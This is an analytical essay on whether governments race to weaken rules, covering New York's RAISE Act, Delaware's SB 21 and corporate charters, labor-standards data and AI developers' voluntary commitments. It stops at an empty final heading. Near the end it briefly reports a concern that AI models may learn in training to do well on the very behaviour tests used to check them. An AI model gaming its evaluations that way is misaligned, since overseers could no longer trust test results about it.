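Politicians refer to other governments' AI rules, sometimes as models to copy. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said that it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the two states. The bill that the legislature had passed in June would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed that ban. These changes weakened the bill, whereas a California effect would have made it stricter. New York ended up with more regulation than it had before but less than its legislature had voted for, which fits Magnuson's race to the middle.

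Other officials have given competition for investment as a reason not to act. In March 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems, saying it would harm job creation and discourage new business investment. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed an AI bill to align with the Trump administration, partly because they feared making the country less attractive to AI companies. Neither case weakened an existing rule, so both are closer to regulatory chill than to a race to the bottom. The motives are also only stated or reported, and Youngkin might have vetoed the bill even if no other state had been competing for the investment.

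Researchers could go beyond examples by collecting the bills, hearings, veto messages and signing statements of many governments and recording each mention of another government's AI rules. They would need to note whether the official was arguing for a stricter or laxer rule, and whether the rule then changed. If governments are racing to the bottom, officials should cite laxer rivals when they weaken rules but seldom cite stricter ones when they strengthen them. Shared wording would help identify imitation, since a legislature that copies a neighbor's definitions probably wanted a compatible law.

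A federal AI law could provide a better test if it set a floor. Amodei wants any such law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, while supporters of preemption want to stop states from making their own rules. A floor would repeat the Finnish tax reform on a larger scale by forcing lax states to tighten their rules while leaving strict ones alone. If California then tightened its own rules, competition with laxer states had probably been holding it back. The same test could work for companies if the law bound only the developers with the weakest safeguards, as long as the others didn't tighten theirs just because they expected the floor to rise.

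## Company charters and the Delaware effect

Company charters, the legal documents that create companies, should be the easiest place to find a race to the bottom. An American company can make any state its legal home, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs disputes between its directors and shareholders. To change its legal home, a company usually needs little more than a shareholder vote and some filings. No factory, office or employee has to move. States also have a financial reason to attract companies. Delaware, long the legal home of about half of American public companies, collects more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Why Should Delaware Care?* (2025). That is nearly a third of the state's revenue.

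If Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions for a race hold anywhere, they should hold for company charters. The expected result is the Delaware effect, in which states loosen their rules to attract companies. Finance researchers sometimes use the same phrase for the higher stock-market value that some of them found for Delaware companies. A clearer name for that finding is the Delaware premium, since it may be evidence against a race.

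### From New Jersey to Delaware

Accounts usually start in 1889, when New Jersey began to attract companies with a permissive law that, among other things, let one company own shares in another. Delaware passed a similar law in 1899. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies looked elsewhere, and Delaware took a lead it has kept since. In a 1933 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis described the competition between states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

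William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave this argument its modern form in 1974. He described a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead" (quoted in Magnuson, *The Race to the Middle*). In Cary's account, managers choose the state where a company incorporates, so states that want fees write laws that suit managers, which hurts shareholders.

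The historical evidence for a race to the bottom is weaker than the argument requires. Lamoreaux calls the New Jersey story overstated, "to say the least". Her later work with Laura Phillips Sawyer found that states also tightened their incorporation laws in the decades after 1889, as shareholders' lawsuits against their own companies prompted legislatures to restrict devices that helped create monopolies. Scholars credit competition between American states with letting companies exist indefinitely, own other companies' shares and raise unlimited capital. But Kahan and Kamar (2002) point out in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* that British law had allowed all three long before, without competing states. American states might therefore have made the same changes without a race.

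### Why investors might prevent a race

Ralph Winter, another law professor, answered Cary in 1977. He argued that if Delaware law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and their low share prices would attract buyers who could replace the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose law investors liked, and states would compete to provide such law. The legal scholar Roberta Romano later called state competition "the genius of American corporate law".

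Cary and Winter agreed that states compete for company charters but disagreed about whether managers or investors decide which states win. Share prices seemed a good way to settle this because shareholders were the ones supposedly harmed. Romano and others thought the results favored Winter. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) reviewed the studies in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* and disagreed.

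### Share prices when companies move

An event study measures how far a share price moves beyond what one would expect from the market that day:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ).

Here *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ is the market's, while *α* and *β* describe how the share has moved with the market in the past. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2. If the market rises by 1 percent and the share by 2.2 percent, the abnormal return is 1 percent.

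Researchers applied this method to companies that announced they were moving their legal home, mostly to Delaware. Bebchuk and colleagues set aside two early studies with unreliable methods and compared the other six.

| Study | Average abnormal return | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Romano, 1985 | +4.18% | 150 |
| Peterson, 1988 | +0.27% | 30 |
| Bradley and Schipani, 1989 | +1.04% | 32 |
| Netter and Poulsen, 1989 | +0.93% | 36 |
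| Wang, 1995 | +0.97% | 145 |
| Heron and Lewellen, 1998 | −0.15% | 294 |

Weighted by the number of companies, the average gain is 1.16 percent. Without Romano's study, it drops to about 0.3 percent. Even a gain of 1 percent is modest, since companies see about the same gain when they introduce secret ballots for shareholders, which few people regard as a major reform.

It is also doubtful that Delaware law caused the gains. Companies rarely change their legal home without some other plan in mind. In Romano's sample, 63 of the 150 were also pursuing a program of acquisitions, which investors tend to welcome. Managers can choose when to hold the vote, and they have reason to hold it when business is good and shareholders are content. In several of the studies, most of the abnormal gains came well before the announcement, as one would expect if good performance led to the move. Heron and Lewellen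 excluded companies that made another important announcement at the same time, such as a higher dividend, and theirs is the only negative average in the table.

When a company moves to strengthen its takeover defenses, investors may also infer that its managers fear a takeover. Since buyers usually pay more than the market price, the shares may rise even if investors dislike the defenses. Heron and Lewellen still found that the shares of companies with this motive fell. The shares of companies that moved to limit their directors' liability rose, so investors do not treat every rule that favors directors as a loss.

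Romano and Sanjai Bhagat replied that if other events explained the gains, companies that reincorporated for different reasons should have had different gains. In Romano's 1985 data, the gains did not differ by a statistically significant amount among three such groups. But she had sorted companies partly by what they did in the following year and by what they told her privately long afterward, and investors could not have known either at the time. She had also warned that sorting errors might be hiding real differences.

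### Are Delaware companies worth more?

Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, avoided the problem of timing by comparing companies' values rather than their moves. He used Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies had a Q about 5 percent higher than similar companies elsewhere, and they were more likely to receive takeover bids.

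The premium varied too much from year to year for Delaware law to be a likely cause. It was 12 percent in 1986 and 5 percent in 1987, then 4 percent in 1991 and 12 percent in 1992. The law did not change enough in those years to triple its value to investors.

The premium later disappeared. In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, Subramanian (2004) found the premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. In a 2002 draft, he had reported a premium of 2 to 3 percent for Delaware companies in general. One possible reason for the change is that Delaware's takeover law became friendlier to managers in the mid-1990s, when it became clearer that a board could simply refuse a hostile offer. Another is that managers by then owned more shares and options, so they gained more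 from selling the company and had less reason to resist, whatever the law. The companies that chose Delaware in the 1980s may also have been unusual.

That last explanation is an example of selection, in which the companies that choose a state differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that large New York law firms may steer clients to Delaware, and that these clients may have more ambitious managers. Suppose Delaware law has no effect on a company's value, and that 100 companies that use these firms are worth $110 million each, while 100 that use local lawyers are worth $100 million each.

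| | Worth $110 million | Worth $100 million | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Delaware | 80 | 40 | $106.7 million |
| Stay in their home state | 20 | 60 | $102.5 million |

Delaware companies could be worth 4 percent more on average even if no company would gain by moving there, because more valuable companies might be more likely to choose Delaware. Daines tried to rule this out by comparing older companies, whose original reasons for choosing a state should matter less, and by accounting for the prestige of the banks that took companies public. But if a company could raise its value by 5 percent with a few filings, the many that declined must have differed from the others in some way. Bebchuk and Cohen found that the usual data on companies explained only 13 percent of the variation in whether they chose Delaware.

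In a later study, *The Incorporation Choices of IPO Firms* (2002), Daines found that companies going public chose either Delaware or their home state, rather than considering all fifty states. Their lawyers had a large influence on the choice.

Later estimates depend on the sample and the measure. A study summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) covered 16 years, included foreign companies and found a higher Tobin's Q for Delaware companies. In *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?*, Francis (2015) looked at the return investors demand for holding a company's shares and found signs that Delaware companies were worth less.

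### A premium in a bad market

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that competition between states could have harmed shareholders even if Delaware law does make companies worth more. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million under the laws states would write if they did not compete. Competition for managers' favor makes every state's law worse and lowers that value to $95 million. Delaware's experienced judges and large body of past decisions add $2 million for companies incorporated there. A researcher would find that Delaware companies are worth $2 million more than others and might conclude that competition helps shareholders, although it has cost even the shareholders of Delaware companies $3 million.

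Some evidence suggests that good courts make companies more valuable. Dammann (2017), in *Business Courts and Firm Performance*, used difference-in-differences to study states that created specialized courts for business disputes. Tobin's Q rose by 5 to 7 percent at companies that gained access to these courts. Part of Delaware's appeal may therefore come from its courts rather than from how strict or lax its rules are.

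Bebchuk and Cohen instead asked what kind of law attracts companies. They studied antitakeover laws, which make it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes. Investors tend to dislike these laws. In one study of 40 such laws, share prices fell by about 0.3 percent on average when news of a proposal first appeared. If Winter was right, states that passed antitakeover laws should have lost companies.

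Bebchuk and Cohen scored each state from zero to five by how many standard antitakeover laws it had, and compared the scores with where 6,530 public companies were incorporated at the end of 1999. States with all five laws kept 49 percent of their local companies, and the paper estimates that they would have kept only 23 percent without the laws. Of the ten states other than Delaware that attracted the most companies from elsewhere, eight had at least four of the laws.

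Three states had gone further. Pennsylvania and Ohio could make hostile bidders hand over short-term profits, and Massachusetts required companies to elect their boards in stages, so that a bidder could not replace a whole board at once. Share prices fell substantially when these laws passed, but Bebchuk and Cohen found no clear sign that the three states lost companies as a result. Subramanian had found such a loss, but he had treated the three states' laws as one kind and had not accounted for other differences between states. When Bebchuk and Cohen treated the laws separately and accounted for those differences, the loss disappeared.

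These results support Cary's view, but they come from a single date. Winter and Romano thought that states passed antitakeover laws to protect influential local companies rather than to attract new ones. A company with influence in the legislature might get the law it wants and also have other reasons to stay, so the law would appear to have kept it there. Bebchuk and Cohen controlled for each state's population, income, region and political leaning, but not for this influence. Since states passed most of the laws between 1985 and 1991, comparing the same states before and after would be more convincing.

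### Do states compete at all?

Kahan and Kamar questioned whether states compete for incorporations, as Cary and Winter had both assumed. They calculated how much tax each state would gain per year if one more large public company incorporated there but did no business there.

| State | Yearly gain from one company, 2002 |
|---|---|
| Delaware | $150,000 |
| Georgia | $5,000 |
| Virginia | $850 |
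| Nevada | $85 |
| Texas | $0 |

Every state not shown would have gained less than $500. Maryland could have attracted 2,000 public companies, a fifth of the market, and still earned only $200,000 a year. Nevada, supposedly Delaware's main rival, collected $26,200 a year from all its public companies, compared with general tax revenue of more than $3.7 billion over two years. Nevada also seems not to have been trying to win companies from Delaware and its specialist judges, since its legislature met only every other year and its new business court used juries.

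Delaware was meanwhile making about $500 million a year from company charters. Kahan and Kamar attribute the lack of challengers partly to the cost of building courts and case law to match Delaware's, and partly to politics. A legislator in another state would have to spend money and offend local interests for a reward that might arrive years later.

If they are right, manager-friendly laws in most states come from lobbying by local companies. Delaware may have to match those laws to keep its own companies, so its law could become laxer even though no other state is trying to compete. Romano (2005) maintained that state competition did produce American corporate law, and warned policymakers not to overlook the American experience with such competition.

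Magnuson's race to the middle, in which states copy one another, would explain why American states' corporate laws are so similar. He warns that a mediocre rule can crowd out a better one once enough states have adopted it, and that companies gain little from being free to move when the law is nearly the same everywhere. Similarity also makes measurement harder, because comparing states cannot show the harm done by a bad rule that all fifty share.

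### Delaware loosens its law

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Tesla's $56 billion pay package for its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was considering leaving Delaware too, and less than three weeks later Delaware legislators introduced the bill SB 21.

SB 21 mainly concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it, such as a founder who sells the company another business he owns. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that the law can protect such a deal from lawsuits if independent directors or independent shareholders have approved it. The law also limits shareholders' right to inspect company records. The governor signed the bill 36 days after it was introduced. He had asked for such a bill by the end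 of the month to preserve Delaware's position as companies left, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Enacts Significant Changes to Delaware General Corporation Law*. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026.

Few cases satisfy Carruthers and Lamoreaux's second condition so plainly, because officials changed a rule in the direction that companies' controllers wanted and openly said they did so to keep companies. Texas followed in May and June 2025 with amendments that reduced the risk of lawsuits against directors. It may have had other motives, because its legislature had been courting business for years. If Texas's taxes still work as they did in 2002, the state gains nothing from a company that merely registers there, so fees can hardly explain its campaign.

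Researchers disagree about whether SB 21 harmed shareholders. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest from other states around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public. The Delaware companies did 1.4 percent worse, a loss that Khoo and Tallarita put at roughly $700 billion in a piece for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. But in *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025), Aaron Dolgoff and Tiago Duarte-Silva, two consultants at CRA, found no difference.

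The two studies can differ without either being mistaken. Dolgoff and Duarte-Silva looked only at companies in the S&P 500 index and followed them for more than five weeks, until the signing. Other news in that time could easily hide an effect of 1 or 2 percent. Khoo and Tallarita focused on the announcement, but all their companies had the same event date, so a thousand share prices are much less informative than a thousand separate events. If bad news for technology companies arrived that week, it might have hurt Delaware companies more. Khoo and Tallarita also found that the losses were concentrated in companies with large shareholders, the ones SB 21 affects most. This supports their interpretation, but many of those companies are founder-led technology businesses, so bad technology news could also explain the pattern.

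### Who has left

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts companies worth at least $250 million that changed their legal home. Between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, 33 left Delaware, mostly for Nevada or Texas, and five moved in. The 33 are fewer than 1 percent of the 3,579 American companies of that size on the main stock exchanges. Delaware's annual franchise tax is at most $250,000 per company, so the departures cost the state at most about $8 million a year, or 0.4 percent of what it collects from companies. With SB 21, legislators were responding more to feared losses than to actual ones, which makes the bill a good example of Barney Frank's complaint about threats nobody can check.

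The companies leaving Delaware are not typical. In six of the nine largest departures, one person or a pair of founders held more than a third of the votes, which is how SB 21 defines control. Michael Dell had 78 percent of the votes at Dell Technologies, so shareholder approval of its move to Texas is weak evidence of what other investors wanted. When ownership was more dispersed, the votes were often close. FirstCash, whose largest shareholder had 11 percent, won its vote with 54 percent, and Archer Aviation lost its vote with 31 percent.

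Measures of Delaware's popularity with new companies point in different directions.

| Measure | Delaware's share |
|---|---|
| Companies going public, 2022–24 | Over 80% |
| Companies going public in 2025, worth over $250 million | 77% |
| Companies going public in 2025, by a different count | Just under 62% |
| Companies going public in early 2026, worth over $250 million | 87% |
| The same companies, weighted by market value | 7% |

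*DExit* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports the lower figure for 2025, using data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey. SpaceX, a Texas corporation that went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, accounts for most of the gap between the last two rows. Saul Ewing's *Reassessing "DExit"* reports that the number of new companies of all kinds registering in Delaware also grew in 2025. The legal scholar Verstein points out that researchers know surprisingly little about where American companies have their legal homes because each state keeps its own records.

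Moving to Nevada reduces shareholders' rights. ISS's *The U.S. Reincorporation Race* notes that shareholders there find it harder to remove directors, and that a company can excuse its directors from liability for disloyalty, which most states forbid. Yet Eldar's *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices. The website Reincorporation Tracker examined 47 recent announcements of moves and found an average abnormal return of −0.22 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few companies, the true average could be anywhere from a loss of about 1 percent to a gain of more than half a percent, so the result cannot settle the argument between Cary and Winter.

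There was a symbolic departure in July 2026, when ExxonMobil moved to Texas. It had been a New Jersey company since the nineteenth century.

### The legal homes of AI developers

Most leading American AI developers are Delaware companies.

| Developer | Legal home |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation, under a Delaware nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation |
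| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a Delaware corporation |
| Meta | Delaware |
| Amazon | Delaware |
| Microsoft | Washington |
| xAI | Formed in Nevada; bought in 2026 by SpaceX, a Texas corporation |

A public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

Companies can easily change which corporate law governs them, largely because little else depends on where they are incorporated. In particular, a developer's place of incorporation has little effect on which AI safety laws it must follow. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also apply to developers incorporated elsewhere, so OpenAI could not escape either law by reincorporating in Texas. A researcher who counted reincorporations would therefore learn almost nothing about a race to the bottom in AI safety laws.

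Corporate law can still affect safety indirectly. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft after two fatal crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Similar suits could one day put pressure on an AI developer's board. The original *DExit* article, by Analysis Group researchers, found that companies that left Delaware often cited other states' limits on directors' liability. Such limits could weaken that pressure even if legislators passed them without considering AI.

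The clearest case of a legal home affecting AI safety is that of OpenAI, which began as a Delaware charity based in California. State attorneys general enforce the rule that a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of both states. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring with conditions. The nonprofit appoints the business's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.

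OpenAI could not leave Delaware as Tesla had, because changing its legal home would not have released the charity's assets from their purpose, and California also had authority over them. The difficulty of leaving let officials bargain for safety conditions, even in Delaware, whose attorney general may have had reason to be lenient because the state earns more from companies than any other and had just loosened its law to keep them. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, which the company said it had no plans to do. It later promised the state that it would stay. Few other AI developers have a charity's assets to protect, so officials may not have the same leverage over them.

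### What share prices leave out

Kahan and Kamar's calculation of what states gain from incorporations is worth repeating for AI before anyone looks for a race between governments. A state that becomes a developer's legal home may gain a few thousand dollars in fees, or nothing. A state that attracts a data center gains construction work and property taxes, and one that attracts a headquarters gains highly paid residents. Governments are therefore more likely to relax rules on land, power or taxes than rules on how a company tests its models, unless developers make lighter safety rules a condition of investing. Researchers could estimate each government's potential gains and check whether those with the most to gain are the ones that loosen their rules.

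Winter's argument is harder to apply to AI. If it works at all, it works because bad corporate law harms the same people who set the share price. Many of the people AI could harm own no shares. Suppose a developer shortens its safety tests, which earns it an extra $2 billion but adds $5 billion to the expected harm from accidents. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of that harm, its shareholders gain $1.5 billion while everyone else loses $4.5 billion. The share price should rise, and the decision would look like a success in an event study. Even a fall in the price would be hard to interpret at Alphabet or Meta, because the effect of one change in safety policy is tiny next to the value of the advertising business.

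Selection also makes it hard to tell whether a company's legal form affects its safety practices. Founders who care about safety are probably more likely to set up a public benefit corporation, just as ambitious companies may have chosen Delaware. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations and received the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, but that may not mean the legal form made them more careful. Comparing one developer before and after a change of form would help. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which had started as a benefit corporation in Nevada, had given up that status by May 2024. The company was then little more than a year old, so it had hardly any earlier safety record to compare.

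## Labor standards on paper and in practice

A government can make it illegal to fire union members and still let employers do it. Researchers who study labor standards have separate data on workers' legal rights and on how employers and officials treat workers in practice, so they can examine whether governments compete by rewriting their laws or by ignoring violations. The distinction matters for AI because developers write many of their own safety commitments and also decide how strictly to apply them.

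### How researchers score labor rights

Much of this research uses data that the political scientists Layna Mosley and Saika Uno compiled for 1985 to 2002. They looked for 37 kinds of violation of workers' collective rights, such as the rights to form unions, bargain and strike. Twenty-one of these are gaps in a country's laws, and the rest are violations in practice, such as detaining union members. Mosley and Uno drew on the US State Department's human rights reports, International Labor Organization (ILO) committees that review complaints, and an international union confederation's surveys. They weighted each kind of violation by how severe experts judged it to be, then gave each country one score for laws and another for practices. Higher scores mean better protection. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) explains this method.

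Each kind of violation counts at most once a year, so a government that jails one organizer loses as many points as one that jails a hundred. The scores also leave out minimum wages and working conditions, so a country could let its factories become more dangerous without losing points.

The correlation between the two scores is only 0.20, so a country's laws are a weak predictor of its practices. International agreements may widen the gap. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries that had ratified two ILO conventions on unions and bargaining had slightly better laws than otherwise similar countries but slightly worse practices. Governments may ratify conventions to please foreign critics and then ignore violations. But workers with new legal rights also have more to complain about, and the data include their complaints, which could make practices look worse.

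Even laws are hard to score, because some protect everyone and others protect hardly anyone. Fishback, Holmes and Allen (2008), in *Lifting the Curse of Dimensionality*, recorded which American states had each of 135 labor laws between 1900 and 1925. They sorted the laws into 17 categories and gave each state a score in each category:

score = Σ(*L*ᵢ × *S*ᵢ) / *m*.

Here *L*ᵢ is 1 if the state has law *i* and 0 otherwise, *S*ᵢ is the share of workers the law covers, and *m* is the number of possible laws in the category. Suppose a category has four possible laws, and a state has one that covers all workers and another that covers only bakers, who are 2 percent of workers. The state scores 1.02 divided by 4, or about 0.26, whereas a simple count of its laws would give 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. The weighted scores and simple counts had correlations above 0.96, so the choice between them made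 little difference to comparisons between states.

Fishback and his colleagues also collected data on how much each state spent to administer and enforce its labor laws, which is closer to a measure of practice. Fishback had argued earlier that many of these laws passed because large employers supported them, and that employers often did so because the laws codified what they already did. A new law can therefore leave practice unchanged even when everyone obeys it, as may have happened with California's SB 53.

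### Labor laws that spread through trade

Before 1914, labor laws became stricter while trade grew. *Riding the Wave of Trade* (Huberman and Meissner, 2009) compiles the dates on which countries in Europe and the New World adopted five kinds of labor law, including minimum ages for child workers and compensation for accidents. Rich and poor countries, both democratic and undemocratic, adopted similar laws within a few decades, so domestic politics cannot fully explain the pattern. Britain did not set a minimum working age of 12 until 1901, later than several poorer countries.

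Huberman and Meissner compared pairs of countries year by year and found that governments tended to adopt the stricter labor laws of their main trading partners. They attribute the pattern to the fear of losing markets. A country with strict laws could restrict imports from a laxer partner or refuse to renew a trade treaty. This threat was credible in Europe, where countries sold each other similar manufactured goods and a buyer could turn to another supplier. It was weaker against New World exporters of basic commodities, whose prices depended on world supply and demand.

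There were also races in the other direction. In 1889 Finland limited children aged 12 to 14 to 6.5 hours of work a day. Its exporters lost ground to foreign rivals, and in 1891 it raised the limit to 8.5 hours. Sweden responded by raising its limit for 13-year-olds from 6 hours to 10. Few cases in this literature fit the definition of a race to the bottom so well, because each government loosened a rule and historians can identify who moved first. But it is a single case, and laws generally became stricter.

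These dates show when governments passed laws, not whether factories obeyed them. Huberman and Meissner treat employers' responses as a separate question, but they do find fairly similar numbers of factory inspectors per establishment across countries, except in Italy, which had very few. This makes it less likely that most of the laws were purely symbolic, although the measure would count inspectors even if they never fined anyone.

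Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash found a similar pattern in a 2009 study of 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labor laws tended to have stronger laws themselves, an example of the California effect. The link was weaker for labor practices, so importers seem to have influenced legislators more than factory managers. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that the study did not account for the possibility that countries' standards affect each other, which would bias the estimates.

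### A race through enforcement

Foreign investment and trade may affect workers' rights in opposite ways. Mosley and Uno's *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?* (2007) found that developing countries with more foreign direct investment tended to protect collective rights better, while competition through trade pushed those rights down. In Im and McLaren's model, from *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, globalization makes countries richer, so they choose stricter standards than they would without trade. But when more countries join the world economy, standards can rise or fall, depending on which countries compete with each other.

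Davies and Vadlamannati tested directly whether countries follow each other by estimating a reaction function for 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. They compared three ways of weighting a country's rivals. The table shows how far a country's score falls in the same year if all its rivals' scores fall by one point.

| Rivals that count most | Practices | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Those with large economies | 0.37 | 0.13 (not significant) |
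| Those with high incomes per person | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Those most open to trade | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Davies and Vadlamannati prefer the first set of weights, because governments probably pay more attention to large economies. In those estimates, countries follow each other's practices but not each other's laws. Both scores were falling over the period, so the economists concluded that governments were in a race to the bottom and competed mainly by "turning a blind eye" to violations. In the published version (2013), which covers 135 countries, they again report a stronger effect for practices than for laws.

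If they are right, a researcher who studied only legislation could miss most of a race. A government that weakens a labor law has to do so publicly and may face protests at home and criticism abroad. Cutting back inspections attracts less attention, and the government can still point to its strict law. Konisky and Woods's later finding that American states follow laxer rivals in enforcing federal rules fits this account, since those states could not rewrite federal law.

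However, the contrast between practices and laws depends on the weights used. With the other two sets of weights, countries also followed each other's laws, and with openness weights the estimate was larger for laws than for practices. The race in practices was strong among countries with weak standards (a slope of 0.47) but barely detectable among those with strong ones (0.10). It appeared in Latin America and the Middle East but not in Europe or sub-Saharan Africa.

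Another reason for doubt is that some of the estimates imply a downward spiral that did not happen. When Davies and Vadlamannati combined laws and practices into one score, a country's score depended on its rivals' current scores, with a slope of 0.41, and on its own score the year before, with a slope of 0.75. Because these slopes add up to more than 1, a one-point fall in every country's score would grow by about 27 percent a year, as countries pulled each other down, until scores reached the bottom of the scale. The slopes for practices alone add up to 0.96, so a shared fall would fade, but only by about 6 percent a year.

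### Why the studies disagree

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi later found no race in labor practices. One of their two panels used Mosley's data for 137 countries over the same years, 1985 to 2002, so the measure cannot explain the disagreement. Their estimated slope there was 0.004. In the other panel, which used different data on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, it was −0.025. Neither differed significantly from zero. (Their weights do not add up to one, so the size of these slopes isn't comparable with those in the table.)

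Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked specifically for downward movement in labor standards, which Davies and Vadlamannati had not separated from upward movement. But this does not explain the different results either, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi still found no effect when they included years in which rivals had improved. They also found none when they replaced their controls for five-year periods with a time trend, which the earlier study had used.

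A more likely explanation is how the studies chose each country's rivals. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi gave more weight to countries that exported similar products in large volumes. Cambodia, for example, might have reason to watch China closely, while China could largely ignore Cambodia. Davies and Vadlamannati's preferred weights give almost every country the same few large economies as its main rivals. The rivals' average is therefore nearly the same for every country, so the slope mostly measures whether countries move with the world as a whole, as they might in a global recession.

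When Davies and Vadlamannati compared countries within the same year to remove such common shocks, the slope for practices went from 0.37 to −8.2. They give a good reason to disregard the negative slope. If three equally large countries score 10, 20 and 30, their rivals average 25, 20 and 15. The strictest country has the laxest rivals because the average leaves out its own score, so the slope is negative however governments behave. But without this comparison, the study has no convincing way to separate a race from a common shock.

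The studies also differ in the kind of competition they examine: Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied exports. Countries could lower labor standards to attract investment without doing so to increase exports. Still, given the implausible spiral and the nearly identical lists of rivals, much of the earlier result more likely reflects countries following a global trend than competing with one another. Settling this would require weights based on which countries actually compete for the same investors.

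In a 2013 study, William Olney found a race to the bottom in employment protection laws, which make it difficult or expensive to dismiss workers. When countries loosened these laws, American multinationals invested more there, and the effect was larger for more mobile kinds of investment. He also found evidence that countries undercut each other's rules. The study therefore addresses both of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions, that firms move and that governments respond.

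The measure may well explain why Olney's results differ. He used an index from the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, and dismissal rules impose a direct cost on employers. A government that wants to reduce that cost has to change the law if courts enforce it reliably, but can leave the law unchanged if courts are weak. Competition could therefore affect legislation in countries with reliable courts and enforcement in countries with weak ones.

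### When better reporting looks like worse conduct

Violations appear in data on practices only if somebody notices and reports them, a problem that mostly doesn't affect data on laws. The next table uses invented figures for a country where employers' conduct improves while monitors get better at finding violations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 20 | 15 |
| Share that monitors discover | 30% | 60% |
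| Recorded violations | 6 | 9 |

Violations fell by a quarter, but recorded violations rose by half. The opposite can happen in a country that bans independent unions, where few people may dare to report anything. Its record could look better than that of a country with free unions and a lively press.

Davies and Vadlamannati were aware of this problem. Workers who see better conditions abroad might demand the same at home, win stronger laws and file more complaints. Practices would then appear to worsen while laws improved. The economists rejected this explanation because the scores for both laws and practices fell. But laws could have weakened for other reasons while better reporting lowered the practices score.

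Better reporting could even produce what looked like a race. If the union confederation expanded its surveys one year, recorded practices would worsen in many countries at once, while scores for laws would hardly change. Countries would seem to follow each other in practice but not in law. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how many countries each source covered every year and how much effort went into finding violations. They could also repeat the analysis separately for each source, since a change in one organization's methods should not affect the others.

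### Scoring AI developers' promises

As with labor standards, what AI developers promise can differ from what they do. In July 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which promised, among other things, to test their models before release and protect them from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

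Like the scorecards, these scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a zero for security may only mean that a company published nothing about it. Companies have good reason to keep some security details secret, since they could help thieves. The scores also come from one point in time, so they cannot show whether companies were keeping fewer promises than before.

Many promises are also too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Companies report results from tests of whether their models behave as intended, but the models may have learned in training to do well on those particular tests. An ILO committee can at least compare a complaint with the text of a convention that many countries have ratified, whereas each AI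 developer writes its own promises.

Coverage matters too, as it did for the bakers. Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so a rule that covers only public releases leaves out that use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework, which supplements its main safety policy, contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. A count of published policies would credit Anthropic with two documents without showing which uses of its models each one covers. A version of Fishback and colleagues' index could weight each promise by the share of a developer's models or computing power that it covers.

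### Shorter tests under the same promise

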